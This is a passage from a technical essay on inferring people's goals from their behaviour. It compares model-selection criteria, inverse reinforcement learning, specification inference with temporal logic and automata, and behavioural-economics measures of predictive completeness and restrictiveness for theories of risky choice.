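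### Cake or fruit

Suppose a man chooses between cake and fruit at a canteen. He makes 100 choices on the spot and takes cake 60 times. He makes another 100 a day ahead and orders cake 45 times. Model 1 gives him one taste parameter, so he chooses cake with the same probability in both situations. Model 2 gives him a separate taste parameter for each situation.

Model 1 fits best when the probability of choosing cake equals cake's overall share of the choices, 105 out of 200, or 0.525. Model 2 fits best with probabilities of 0.60 on the spot and 0.45 a day ahead. If he is noisily rational with β = 1, Model 1 implies that cake is worth 0.10 more to him than fruit, while Model 2 implies that it is worth 0.41 more on the spot and 0.20 less a day ahead.

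The log-likelihoods are

Model 1: 105 ln 0.525 + 95 ln 0.475 = −138.38

Model 2: 60 ln 0.60 + 40 ln 0.40 + 45 ln 0.45 + 55 ln 0.55 = −136.12.

AIC multiplies each log-likelihood by −2 and adds 2 per parameter, which gives 276.76 + 2 = 278.76 for Model 1 and 272.23 + 4 = 276.23 for Model 2. BIC instead adds ln 200, or 5.30, per parameter, which gives 282.06 for Model 1 and 282.83 for Model 2.

The marginal likelihood needs a prior. With a uniform prior on the probability of choosing cake, the marginal likelihood of c cakes and f fruits in a particular order is c! f! / (c + f + 1)!. Model 1 has c = 105 and f = 95, which gives a log marginal likelihood of −140.81. Model 2 has a separate factor for each situation, and their logarithms, −69.41 and −70.90, add up to −140.31.

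| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −138.38 | −136.12 | Model 2 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 278.76 | 276.23 | Model 2 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 282.06 | 282.83 | Model 1 |
| Log marginal likelihood | −140.81 | −140.31 | Model 2, slightly |

The marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of only about 1.65. Model 1's advantage on BIC is also small, and Model 2 would have had the better BIC if the man had taken cake on the spot 62 times instead of 60.

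The scores disagree because they penalise the second parameter by different amounts. Model 2 raises the log-likelihood by 2.26, and a score favours it if the extra penalty is smaller than that. On this scale AIC's penalty is 1 and BIC's is 2.65, so only AIC favours Model 2.

BIC's penalty depends on what counts as the sample size, n. All 200 choices help estimate Model 1's parameter, but only 100 help estimate each of Model 2's. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes versions of BIC for nested data that use different sample sizes for different parameters. Using n = 100 for each of Model 2's parameters lowers its BIC to 281.44, which is below Model 1's.

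The prior has a similar effect on the marginal likelihood. An observer could spread the prior evenly over the value of cake relative to fruit, say from −10 to 10, instead of over the probability of choosing cake. Most of that range implies that the man almost always chooses the same thing, which he does not. Each parameter then lowers a model's marginal likelihood by more, and the marginal likelihood favours Model 1 by almost three to one.

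Description length depends just as much on the code. Boullé and colleagues compare three codes for this kind of data. The most basic one first records how many of the 200 choices were cake, which takes log₂ 201, or 7.65, bits. It then uses −log₂ 0.525 bits for each cake and −log₂ 0.475 bits for each fruit, which brings the total for Model 1 to 207.29 bits. Model 2 needs two such counts and takes 209.69 bits, so Model 1 has the shorter description.

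This code is wasteful because once the receiver knows that there were exactly 105 cakes, the sender only has to indicate which of the sequences with 105 cakes occurred. Boullé and colleagues call the improved version the enumerative code and show that its length equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood under a uniform prior. It takes 203.14 bits for Model 1 and 202.42 for Model 2, so Model 2 is preferred. Under normalised maximum likelihood, the lengths are practically equal, at 203.84 and 203.82 bits.

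| Criterion | Extra penalty for Model 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | Model 2 |
| Marginal likelihood, even prior on probabilities (same as enumerative code) | 1.77 | Model 2 |
| BIC with a separate n for each parameter | 1.96 | Model 2 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 2.25 | Model 2, barely |
| BIC with n = 200 | 2.65 | Model 1 |
| Marginal likelihood, even prior on values from −10 to 10 | 3.31 | Model 1 |
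| Plainest two-part code | 3.93 | Model 1 |

Criteria that ignore the data mostly favour Model 1. Its program is shorter in any ordinary programming language, because Model 2's program needs a second number and has to check which situation the man is in. Model 1 also has the lower VC dimension if each model is treated as a class of rules that predict the likelier option. Model 1 always predicts the same option in both situations, so its VC dimension is 1. Model 2 can produce all four combinations of predictions, so its VC dimension is 2. Counting assumptions favours Model 2 instead, because Model 1 is Model 2 with the added assumption that the two tastes are equal. Sober notes that people describe simpler theories both as having fewer parameters and as making fewer assumptions, and that these descriptions conflict when one model is a special case of another.

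All three codes also take more than 200 bits for either model, but the sender could state 200 choices between two options in 200 bits without any model. This is equivalent to assuming that the man picks at random, a hypothesis with no adjustable parameters. Its log-likelihood is −138.63, so its AIC and BIC are both 277.26. AIC ranks it between Model 2 and Model 1, while BIC and the marginal likelihood with either prior rank it first. The man might pick at random because he likes cake and fruit equally, or because his planner ignores his goal.

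### Two readings of Model 2

Suppose the observer settles on Model 2. It describes how the man's choices differ between the two situations, but not why. His tastes may change, so that he wants cake when it is in front of him and fruit when he thinks about tomorrow. Or he may have one goal throughout and be biased towards the present.

For the present-bias reading, let g be how much more he values cake than fruit, and b a bias that makes cake more appealing on the spot. He then acts as if cake were worth g + b more than fruit when choosing on the spot, and g more when choosing a day ahead. The best fit is g = −0.20 and b = 0.61, so his goal slightly favours fruit. The predicted probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45, as before. Every pair of tastes corresponds to one combination of g and b that makes the same predictions, and vice versa.

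Both readings therefore have a log-likelihood of −136.12, two parameters and 200 observations, so their AIC is 276.23 and their BIC is 282.83. Adding a million more choices of the same kind would not break the tie, and neither would counting n differently in BIC.

The two readings also have the same marginal likelihood if the observer gives each combination of g and b the prior density of the corresponding pair of tastes, because the same predictions are then averaged with the same weights. Its logarithm is −140.31. Both readings have a VC dimension of 2. Their shortest programs differ in length by at most a few instructions, since a single addition or subtraction converts one reading into the other.

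An observer can break the tie by assuming more. Suppose she is sure that the bias can only make cake more appealing on the spot, so b is never negative. This rules out half the prior and doubles the density of the rest. Because the man's choices fit a positive bias well, the marginal likelihood of the present-bias reading nearly doubles, and its logarithm rises to about −139.63. The VC dimension falls to 1, because no remaining version predicts fruit on the spot and cake a day ahead. AIC and BIC stay the same, since the best fit already had a positive b and there are still two parameters. But another observer could assume that people's desire for cake only grows as it gets closer, which would give the changing-tastes reading the same advantage.

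Measuring simplicity by counting kinds of things leads back to Sober's problem about egoism. The present-bias reading has one desire and one bias, while the changing-tastes reading has two desires and no bias. Which is simpler depends on whether an extra desire adds more complexity than an extra bias, a judgement about goals and planners that we cannot settle from the man's choices.

On a third reading, which has the same scores, his choices on the spot show what he really wants, and he is too virtuous when he plans ahead. His goal is then cake, which he values 0.41 more than fruit, and the bias of −0.61 affects his advance orders.

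Suppose the canteen wants to help him and considers requiring orders a day ahead. All three readings predict that he would then have cake on 45 days in 100 instead of 60. This would bring him closer to what he wants if he is biased towards the present, but further from it if he is too virtuous when he plans, in which case the canteen should let him choose at the counter every day. If his tastes really change, the canteen would have to decide whether to serve what he wanted yesterday or what he wants now.

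## Choosing the shortest goal in a fixed language

The explanations of the man's behaviour in the canteen tie because an observer can replace a desire with a bias without changing any prediction. Many computer scientists avoid such ties by fixing in advance a model of how people plan and a language for describing their goals. Among the goals that explain the behaviour, they then prefer those that are short in that language. An observer who assumes that the man is noisily rational never considers present bias, and only has to decide whether the man has one taste or two.

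### A margin and a penalty

Ng and Russell proposed the first rule of this kind in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed a perfect planner and wrote a goal as a table with one reward per state. Among the tables that make the observed policy optimal, they chose the one that maximises

Σ margin(s) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over the states. The margin is how much better the observed action is than the next best one, and λ is the price of a unit of reward. The penalty is what makes the rule favour rewards that are zero in most states, as mentioned earlier. The rule also needs a cap on rewards, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, because otherwise the margins could grow without limit.

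In the bakery example, let the states be work, bakery and home, with γ = 0.9. Staying at home forever is worth 10R(home), and going to the bakery first is worth R(bakery) + 9R(home), so the margin at work is R(bakery) − R(home). If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, any λ below 1 gives the bakery a reward of 1 and home a reward of −1, while any λ above 1 makes every reward zero. The observer concludes either that the woman loves the bakery and hates being at home, or that she wants nothing. He cannot conclude that she likes the walk, because the table has no entry for the street.

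For problems too large to list every state's reward in a table, Ng and Russell represented the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, such as a car's average speed. The choice of features limits which goals the method can infer.

### Goals as rules

A reward table also can't express a goal that depends on what has already happened. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It should reach a yellow tile to recharge and stay off red lava tiles. If it steps on a blue tile it gets wet, and must then dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The robot's position on a yellow tile therefore doesn't show whether it has succeeded. The remedy mentioned earlier, including the history in the state, would make the number of states grow exponentially.

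Rewards can also fail in new surroundings. In the same example, rewards learned from demonstrations lead the robot safely to a charger, but once one charging tile is removed, they lead it through lava. The rule "never touch red" excludes that path on any map.

*Specification inference* looks for such rules, which are the task specifications introduced earlier. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. H a means that a has held at every step so far, P a means that a has held at least once, and a S b means that a has held ever since b last did. The drying rule is then

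H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

Under this rule, after the robot visits blue, it must visit brown before it next visits yellow. The chosen grammar produces 930 candidate rules from the four colours, including the odd requirement that the robot be wet before it enters lava.

### How well a rule explains a demonstration

To compare the candidates, an observer needs the probability of a demonstration under each rule. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the rule, q the probability that random moves would satisfy it, and u(ξ) the probability that random moves would produce the path ξ. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out distribution over paths that is consistent with p, which gives

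P(ξ | rule) = u(ξ) × p/q if ξ satisfies the rule,

P(ξ | rule) = u(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two rules, and random moves would satisfy one half the time and the other a tenth of the time. With p = 1 for both, the narrower rule makes the demonstrations (0.5/0.1)⁵ = 3,125 times as likely as the broader one does.

The likelihood therefore favours narrow rules. The narrowest rule that fits is a list of the five demonstrated paths, the trivial goal of doing exactly what one did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treated all candidates as equally probable, except those that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance, so their prior did not penalise the list for its size. The list was not a candidate because their grammar cannot express it.

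In the experiment, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, and a person gave five demonstrations to convey the rest. Calculating q is the slow step, but the algorithm can skip it for many candidates because, when one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the narrower rule always scores at least as well. The algorithm ordered the 930 candidates by implication and had to calculate q for only 172 of them. It took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the drying rule.

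When the world is partly random, this likelihood wrongly lets the predicted demonstrator count on good luck. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) replaced it with one based on a noisily rational planner who allows for future randomness and receives a single reward at the end for satisfying the rule. They set the size of the reward so that this planner succeeds as often as the demonstrator did.

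They tested the algorithm on six demonstrations of the recharging task with a limit of ten steps, in a world where the agent slips to the left with probability 1/32 on each move. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off in time, but they did not label it as a failure in the algorithm's input. The table shows the natural logarithm of each rule's likelihood, relative to having no task.

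| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, never recharge wet | 27 |
| Recharge, never recharge wet | 15 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| No task | 0 |
| Avoid lava, never recharge wet | −2 |
| Never recharge wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |

The true rule makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely as its nearest rival does. Adding the lava clause to "recharge" alone lowers the score by 1, but adding it when the drying clause is already present raises the score by 12.

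### A prior that falls with size

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared only eight rules and left the prior open, though they considered a good one essential for avoiding overfitting or for learning from just one or two demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, supplied one. Their language is the finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states as it reads the colours along a path, and accepts the path if it finishes in an approved state. A rule's size is the number of bits needed to write down its automaton, and most of these bits describe the moves from one state to another. Each rule then has an energy,

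U = size + θ × surprise,

where the surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the demonstrations' probability. The posterior probability of a rule is proportional to e^(−U).

This is the two-part code of the previous section with an adjustable exchange rate between size and surprise, θ, set to 1 here. Because size is in bits and surprise is in natural logarithms, each extra bit divides a rule's probability by about 2.7, whereas a prior that matched the code would divide it by 2. Suppose that adding "pass the bakery" to the rule "get home" adds eight bits, that a random walker would pass the bakery half the time, and that the woman keeps to her rule on nine evenings in ten. Each long walk multiplies the longer rule's likelihood by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 relative to the shorter rule's. An observer therefore needs 14 long walks in a row to prefer the longer rule if he divides by 2.7 for each bit, but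 only 10 if he divides by 2.

There are infinitely many automata, so the algorithm needs a good way to choose which ones to try. Suppose it begins with "reach yellow and avoid red", and the demonstrator slips into water, then makes a detour to a brown tile. The detour is surprising under this rule because a direct path to yellow was available. The algorithm tentatively labels the direct path a failure, searches for small automata that reject it, and checks the demonstration for surprises again. To avoid getting stuck after a bad guess, it sometimes accepts a worse rule, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best rules found so far.

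In one experiment, the algorithm received a single unfinished demonstration and the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In another, it received two complete demonstrations and no other information about the task. Both times it learned that the agent must dry off before recharging, and in the second experiment it also learned that the agent must avoid lava. The automata still differed from the true one where the map and the time limit made the rules practically indistinguishable. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out, nobody can learn that a task forbids lava from demonstrations on a map without any.

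### Templates and reward machines

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) restrict the language further in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. Every rule combines three types of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks to complete, and pairs of subtasks to complete in a given order. They tried three priors over orderings. The first allows only one fixed sequence, the second allows several independent sequences, and the third allows branching trees and favours long chains.

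Their method can favour longer rules over shorter ones. Each candidate condition or subtask enters a rule with probability 0.8, so including it takes 0.32 bits and leaving it out takes 2.32. Their main likelihood also doubles with every clause that a successful demonstration satisfies. When they used a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses, the inferred rules tended to be simple and uninformative.

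The choice of prior affected which rule was inferred. When a simulated agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the prior on trees did better with few demonstrations but had still not recovered every ordering after 30, while the prior on independent sequences eventually recovered the exact rule. Another test used 71 recorded demonstrations by six people setting a dinner table. The true rule was to avoid touching the centrepiece, put out the required pieces, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior on independent sequences, this rule was always among the five most probable. With the prior on trees and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable rule also required the fork to go down before the spoon.

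A temporal logic formula is either satisfied or not, but some goals come in degrees. A *reward machine* is an automaton that gives a reward at each move, so it can represent wanting strong coffee twice as much as weak coffee. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* infers such machines with a prior that favours moves that give no reward (probability 3/4) and moves that leave the machine in the same state (probability 3/5). In a machine with three states, staying in the same state is three times as probable as moving to any one of the other two.

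The researchers began with a uniform prior and found a prior favouring shorter goals useful, but they published no comparison, so it is unclear how much it helped. Because they assumed a nearly perfect planner, the likelihoods were so extreme that any prior became irrelevant. They therefore raised the likelihood to the power 1/T and left the prior unchanged. In the recharging task T fell to 200, which gives the prior 200 times as much weight relative to the likelihood as Bayes' rule would.

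With that adjustment, the method recovered the exact machine for delivering coffee to an office. An agent trained on the inferred rewards earned 0.68 on average, compared with 0.55 for the noisy expert. In the recharging task, however, the method failed to learn the rule against recharging while wet from 1,000 demonstrations, because the expert hardly ever got wet. In the 2021 experiment, one demonstration that included a slip into the water was enough. The method is also given the number of machine states, so its prior is never used to choose between smaller and larger machines.

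*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) likewise presents a method that learns a reward machine from an incomplete record of an optimal policy, without observing the machine's rewards or internal states.

### Letting a language model propose the goals

Recent work replaces the search through small formulas with a language model that writes code. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the model examples of states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and ask for a Python function that assigns higher rewards to the expert states. They score the candidate functions, show the model the states that a function got wrong, ask for a revision, and keep the best functions. After enough rounds, they train an agent using the highest-scoring function as its reward.

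On 20 tasks in a simulated maze, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to infer reward functions that perfectly separated expert states from random ones in new data. An agent trained on a single inferred function covering many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the true reward. A standard neural method with 2,000 demonstrations per task reached 31 per cent. But functions that separated the states perfectly were not always good rewards. On a new task that involved opening matching doors, the inferred function led to 35 per cent success, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward.

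The score has no penalty for length. Sapora and colleagues say their method needs few demonstrations partly because the language model has strong prior knowledge. Anyone can read the resulting goal, but the prior that selected it depends on what the model tends to write, and nobody has written that prior down. When a correct reward function trains an agent poorly, Sapora and colleagues also ask the model to reshape it so that rewards rise steadily along the expert's path. This helps the agent learn, but the code then mixes what the expert wanted with advice on how to achieve it.

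### The case for a fixed language

Every inference from behaviour to goals needs a prior, and a prior based on length in a stated language can at least be inspected. Someone who disagrees with the result can change the language or the exchange rate and run the inference again. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) gives a similar reason for expressing goals as programs, which is that people can then verify them from outside.

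Shah and colleagues' work on simulated air combat shows the benefit. An expert judged whether each of 24 exercises had met three objectives, one of which was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred rule for this objective contained the right limit, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which usually happened in successful missions but had nothing to do with losses. A reader can see the mistake and delete the clause. The method also predicted the expert's verdicts on this objective better than neural networks did, scoring 0.88 against 0.48 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

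An observer can also learn a short rule in a suitable language from very little behaviour, as the experiments with one or two demonstrations show, and combine it cleanly with rules already known. These advantages are greatest when a person is deliberately teaching a task, because teacher and learner then have reason to share a vocabulary.

### What the language decides

In the grid experiments, however, the researchers wrote the true task in the same vocabulary they gave the algorithm. Success there shows that the method can find a short rule when one exists, but separate evidence is needed to determine whether people's own goals are short in any such vocabulary.

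Changing the language can also reverse which of two goals is shorter. Suppose a man runs five errands in the same order every Saturday. He may want to finish them all in any order, or he may care about the order too. In Shah and colleagues' templates, the first goal needs five clauses, and the second needs those five plus ten more to order every pair. An automaton for the first goal needs 32 states, one for each combination of finished errands. An automaton for the second needs fewer, because it only tracks how far he has got and whether he has broken the order.

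| Goal | Clauses in the templates | Smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| All five, in any order | 5 | 32 states, 80 moves |
| All five, in one fixed order | 15 | 7 states, 15 moves |

On size alone, an observer who uses the templates would feel free to rearrange the man's Saturday, and one who uses automata would not.

Even a minor choice of notation can change which goal is shortest. If the woman always gets home by one of two streets, "pass the bakery" and "never take the direct street" describe the same walks. In the temporal logic above, the first is P bakery, with two symbols, and the second is H ¬direct, with three. But P abbreviates ¬H¬, so in a language without P the bakery rule is ¬H¬bakery, with four symbols. The observer would then conclude that she is avoiding the neighbour instead of buying bread. Anyone who relies on length here needs a reason to prefer one language over the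 other.

The observer can also learn part of the language. Algorithms are normally given labels that mark which features of a state matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) show what data are sufficient to learn both the labels and the reward machine, and how to choose which trajectories to extend. The goal must still take the form of a reward machine.

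### Mistakes that become goals

Holding the planner fixed causes a different problem. As in the smoker example, an observer with the wrong model of planning can infer the wrong goal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia give an example with one failed attempt to reach a yellow tile without touching red. Under their planner, which allows for slips, the true task was more than three times as likely as any alternative they tried. The older planner, which assumes good luck, ranked the true task last, below having no task at all.

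The extra rule about forks and spoons may have a similar origin. People put the fork down first in all but four of the 71 demonstrations, perhaps from habit or because of where the cutlery lay. An observer whose model of planning leaves out habits can explain this pattern only as chance or as part of the goal.

A preference for short goals protects against occasional mistakes, which rarely provide enough evidence to justify an extra clause. It cannot protect against mistakes that people repeat, because the penalty for the clause is fixed while the evidence for it keeps growing. At the canteen, giving the man separate tastes for the two situations improved the log-likelihood by 2.26 over 200 choices. If a second taste adds 20 bits to the goal's length, and each bit halves the prior, the evidence would outweigh the penalty after about 1,200 choices at the same rates. From then on, an observer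 who assumes noisy rationality will infer that the man wants cake at the counter and fruit when he orders ahead. If he is actually biased towards the present, further lunches will make the observer more confident of the wrong goal.

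## Choosing the preferences that best predict new choices

An observer who doubts his model of planning can try several and keep whichever best predicts choices he didn't use to fit them. Many behavioural economists judge theories of preference this way. They value simplicity mainly because it helps prevent *overfitting*, which happens when a flexible theory fits accidents in the old choices that don't recur in new ones.

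Much of this work concerns risky choice. In an experiment in Zurich in 2003, 179 people stated the guaranteed amount they valued as much as each of 25 gambles, known as the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. One gamble paid 20 Swiss francs with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing. Its average payout was 19 francs, but *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) reports that people valued it at an average of only 15.16.

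*Expected utility theory* explains this by assuming that each extra franc is worth less to people than the last. If z francs have a value of z^α, then α = 0.185 gives a certainty equivalent of 15.16. *Prospect theory* also allows people to distort the odds. A common version replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight,

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If every franc is worth the same (α = 1) and δ = 1, a γ of about 0.39 also gives 15.16 francs, because a 95 per cent chance gets a weight of only 0.76. Under the first explanation, a 5 per cent chance of 20 francs is worth practically nothing. Under the second, it is worth about 4.8 francs, nearly five times its average payout, so one new choice can distinguish the two explanations.

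### Trading fit against parsimony

Prospect theory includes expected utility theory as a special case (γ = δ = 1), so it always fits old choices at least as well. Two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* examined whether such generalisations improve the fit enough to justify their flexibility.

In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Camerer and Harless (1994) analysed several thousand choices from 23 data sets. Hey (1999) explains in *Comparing Theories* that they assumed one theory describes everybody, and that each person follows one of the patterns of answers it allows, apart from random slips. Each allowed pattern adds a parameter, the share of people who follow it, so theories that allow many patterns are penalised heavily. No single theory won, but the best compromises between fit and number of parameters were expected value, expected utility, prospect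 theory and "mixed fanning", in which aversion to risk can rise over one range of gambles and fall over another. Expected utility fitted well when both gambles in a pair had the same possible prizes, and poorly when they did not.

In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) had each participant make the same 100 choices between pairs of gambles on two occasions. They then used AIC and other tests to compare expected utility theory with its generalisations. For many participants, they could not establish that several of the generalisations were better than expected utility theory.

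*Properties of a measure of predictive success* (Selten, 1991) proposes a measure that doesn't require counting parameters. A theory's score is the share of observed behaviour consistent with it minus the share of all possible behaviour it allows. Hey imagines ten questions, each with the answers Left and Right, and a theory that allows only ten Lefts or ten Rights, which are 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns. If 30 people in 100 answer in either of these ways, the theory scores 0.300 − 0.002 = 0.298. A looser theory that allows half of all patterns and fits 70 of the 100 people scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and a theory that allows every pattern scores 1 − 1 = 0.

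Hey objects that this treats all misses alike, although nine Rights and one Left seem closer to the theory than five of each. A model with an error rate can capture the difference. With the best-fitting rate for each person, the answers with one slip have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039, and those with five have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But calling the single Left a slip assumes that the person did not want it.

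### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's measure fails when the answers are amounts of money. A theory with two or three parameters can exactly match only a vanishingly small share of the possible sets of 25 certainty equivalents. Einsiedler explains that every such theory then counts as maximally restrictive, however much behaviour it can approximate. The economist Drew Fudenberg and several co-authors developed two measures that take near misses into account.

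Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define completeness as

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an average error on new data. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information. Even the best prediction has errors, because people value the same gamble differently.

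In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) report errors in predicting certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that people value as much as a gamble. The error is 98.32 for the crude rule that people value a gamble at its average payout, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieves 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, which makes it 95 per cent complete. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of how people misperceive randomness was only 14 per cent complete.

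*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a theory fits hypothetical behaviour. In the 2020 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of certainty equivalents, requiring only that each amount lie between the gamble's two prizes and never fall when the gamble improves. They fitted the theory to each set, divided its error by the crude rule's, and averaged the results. A theory that can fit any such behaviour scores 0, and one that never improves on the crude rule scores 1.

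| Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and δ | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| γ and δ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full theory fits even random behaviour fairly well. The version with γ and δ is both more complete and more restrictive than the one with α and γ, although they are equally simple by parameter count. These scores depend on what behaviour the researchers consider conceivable. With small changes to the distribution of random behaviour, the full theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and on gambles with three prizes it was 0.50.

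A theory's completeness also benefits from fitting its parameters to people in the same experiment. Einsiedler instead took the parameters from earlier research. With those parameters, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that would disappoint them, kept only 3 per cent.

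Which preferences predict best also depends on how one measures error, and in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues find little agreement on how to do so. In an artificial example from Einsiedler, a theory with a single best parameter value is 78 per cent complete at predicting the average person, but only 34 per cent complete at predicting the whole range of people's answers.

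### Predictors that learn from large data sets

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They kept the structure of each classic theory but let neural networks learn its value and weighting functions. They trained the networks on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each model predicted which gamble most people preferred.

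| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

The unconstrained network takes both gambles as input together, so the appeal of one can depend on the other. The mixture is an attempt to get similar accuracy from a theory that people can understand. It has two value functions and two weighting functions, and blends them differently for different pairs of gambles. The gain over expected utility is under three percentage points, but the mixture implies very different preferences, because how much a person values a prize changes with the alternative gamble.

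The amount of data affected which theory predicted best. The modern version of prospect theory predicted better than the original with as few problems as earlier experiments had used, but slightly worse with more data. Fudenberg and colleagues noted in 2020 that tests on new data tend to favour more flexible models as data sets grow. If simplicity is only a protection against overfitting, an observer with enough data no longer needs it. With their restrictiveness measure, Fudenberg and colleagues instead treat simplicity as desirable in itself.

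Computer scientists have since trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments, so that it can predict behaviour in any experiment described in words. Nobody can list the patterns such a predictor could produce, so it is hard to tell what it rules out. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) solves this by running the whole prediction procedure on invented behaviour.

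They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 a table of gambles with their certainty equivalents and asked for a program to predict others. In one set-up the model wrote the program immediately, and in the other it could first run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. The resulting programs were almost equally complete on the Zurich data, at 0.988 and 0.989, though the model may have seen these public data in training. With 100 invented examples to learn from, the restrictiveness of the first set-up was 0.328 and that of the second was 0.025, so the second could fit almost any sensible pattern. Prospect theory with only α and γ was nearly as complete on the real data and had a restrictiveness of 0.584. (These scores use a slightly different formula and different invented behaviour from the 2020 ones, so they are not directly comparable.)

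On the real data, every program from both set-ups combined a value function with a weighting function, as prospect theory does. That is some evidence that this structure captures something about people, since the second set-up rarely used it for invented behaviour.

A model trained to predict people's choices also reproduces their carelessness. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared Peterson and colleagues' online data with data from a laboratory experiment. A network trained on the laboratory choices had a squared error (multiplied by 100) of 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on online ones. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, the online choices were closer to an even split than the laboratory choices. Thomas and colleagues then assumed that some online participants guessed and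 that the rest chose more noisily than the laboratory participants, which lowered the error on the online problems to 1.53.

Their explanation treats many choices of the worse gamble as errors. Peterson and colleagues' mixture just learns a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble, and does not include a reason why they do. Most observers would accept that choosing the worse gamble is a mistake, because they assume that people want more money, but they don't agree on which of many other choices are mistakes.

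### Different preferences with the same predictions

Suppose a man values a coin toss that pays 20 francs or nothing at 6.67 francs. Prospect theory gives this value when α = γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, because an even chance then gets a weight of one third. Disappointment aversion gives the same value if he counts the disappointing outcome double. Fudenberg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that, for gambles with two prizes, disappointment aversion is equivalent to prospect theory with γ fixed at 1. Each value of δ corresponds to a degree of disappointment aversion, so no number of two-prize gambles could distinguish disappointment aversion from this version of prospect theory.

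Suppose he turns down the coin toss at a price of 8 francs. If he mistakenly treats an even chance as one in three, a friend should tell him that the toss pays 10 francs on average, but if he knows the odds and hates disappointment, he has no mistake to correct.

Changing tastes and present bias tied as explanations of the canteen choices, and they also have the same completeness, restrictiveness and predictive success. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that their measures don't distinguish between two models that predict equally well when the data determine the parameters of only one.

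### What new kinds of data can separate

A defender of prediction can reply that more varied choices would distinguish the two formulas for the coin toss. Gambles with three prizes would do this, because disappointment aversion divides prizes by whether they fall short of what the gamble is worth, while prospect theory weights them by rank. But the observer would still have to interpret the weights in whichever formula predicts better, since a person may give a small chance extra weight because they overestimate it or because they enjoy hoping.

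Another approach is to change how the options are presented without changing the options. Hey reports that people almost never choose a clearly worse gamble when they compare it directly with a better one. But when he asked participants at an economics congress in Tokyo to rank 11 gambles, they put worse gambles above better ones surprisingly often. He suggests that people avoid this mistake only when it is obvious. If someone abandons a choice once they see what it involves, that is good evidence that they did not want it.

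Giving people full information can expose mistaken beliefs in the same way. The person walking to the café would probably turn back if told it was closed. If the man with the coin toss watched a hundred tosses and then became willing to pay 9 francs for one, he had probably been misjudging the odds. But watching so many tosses might also have made a single loss seem less disappointing, in which case his preference would have changed.

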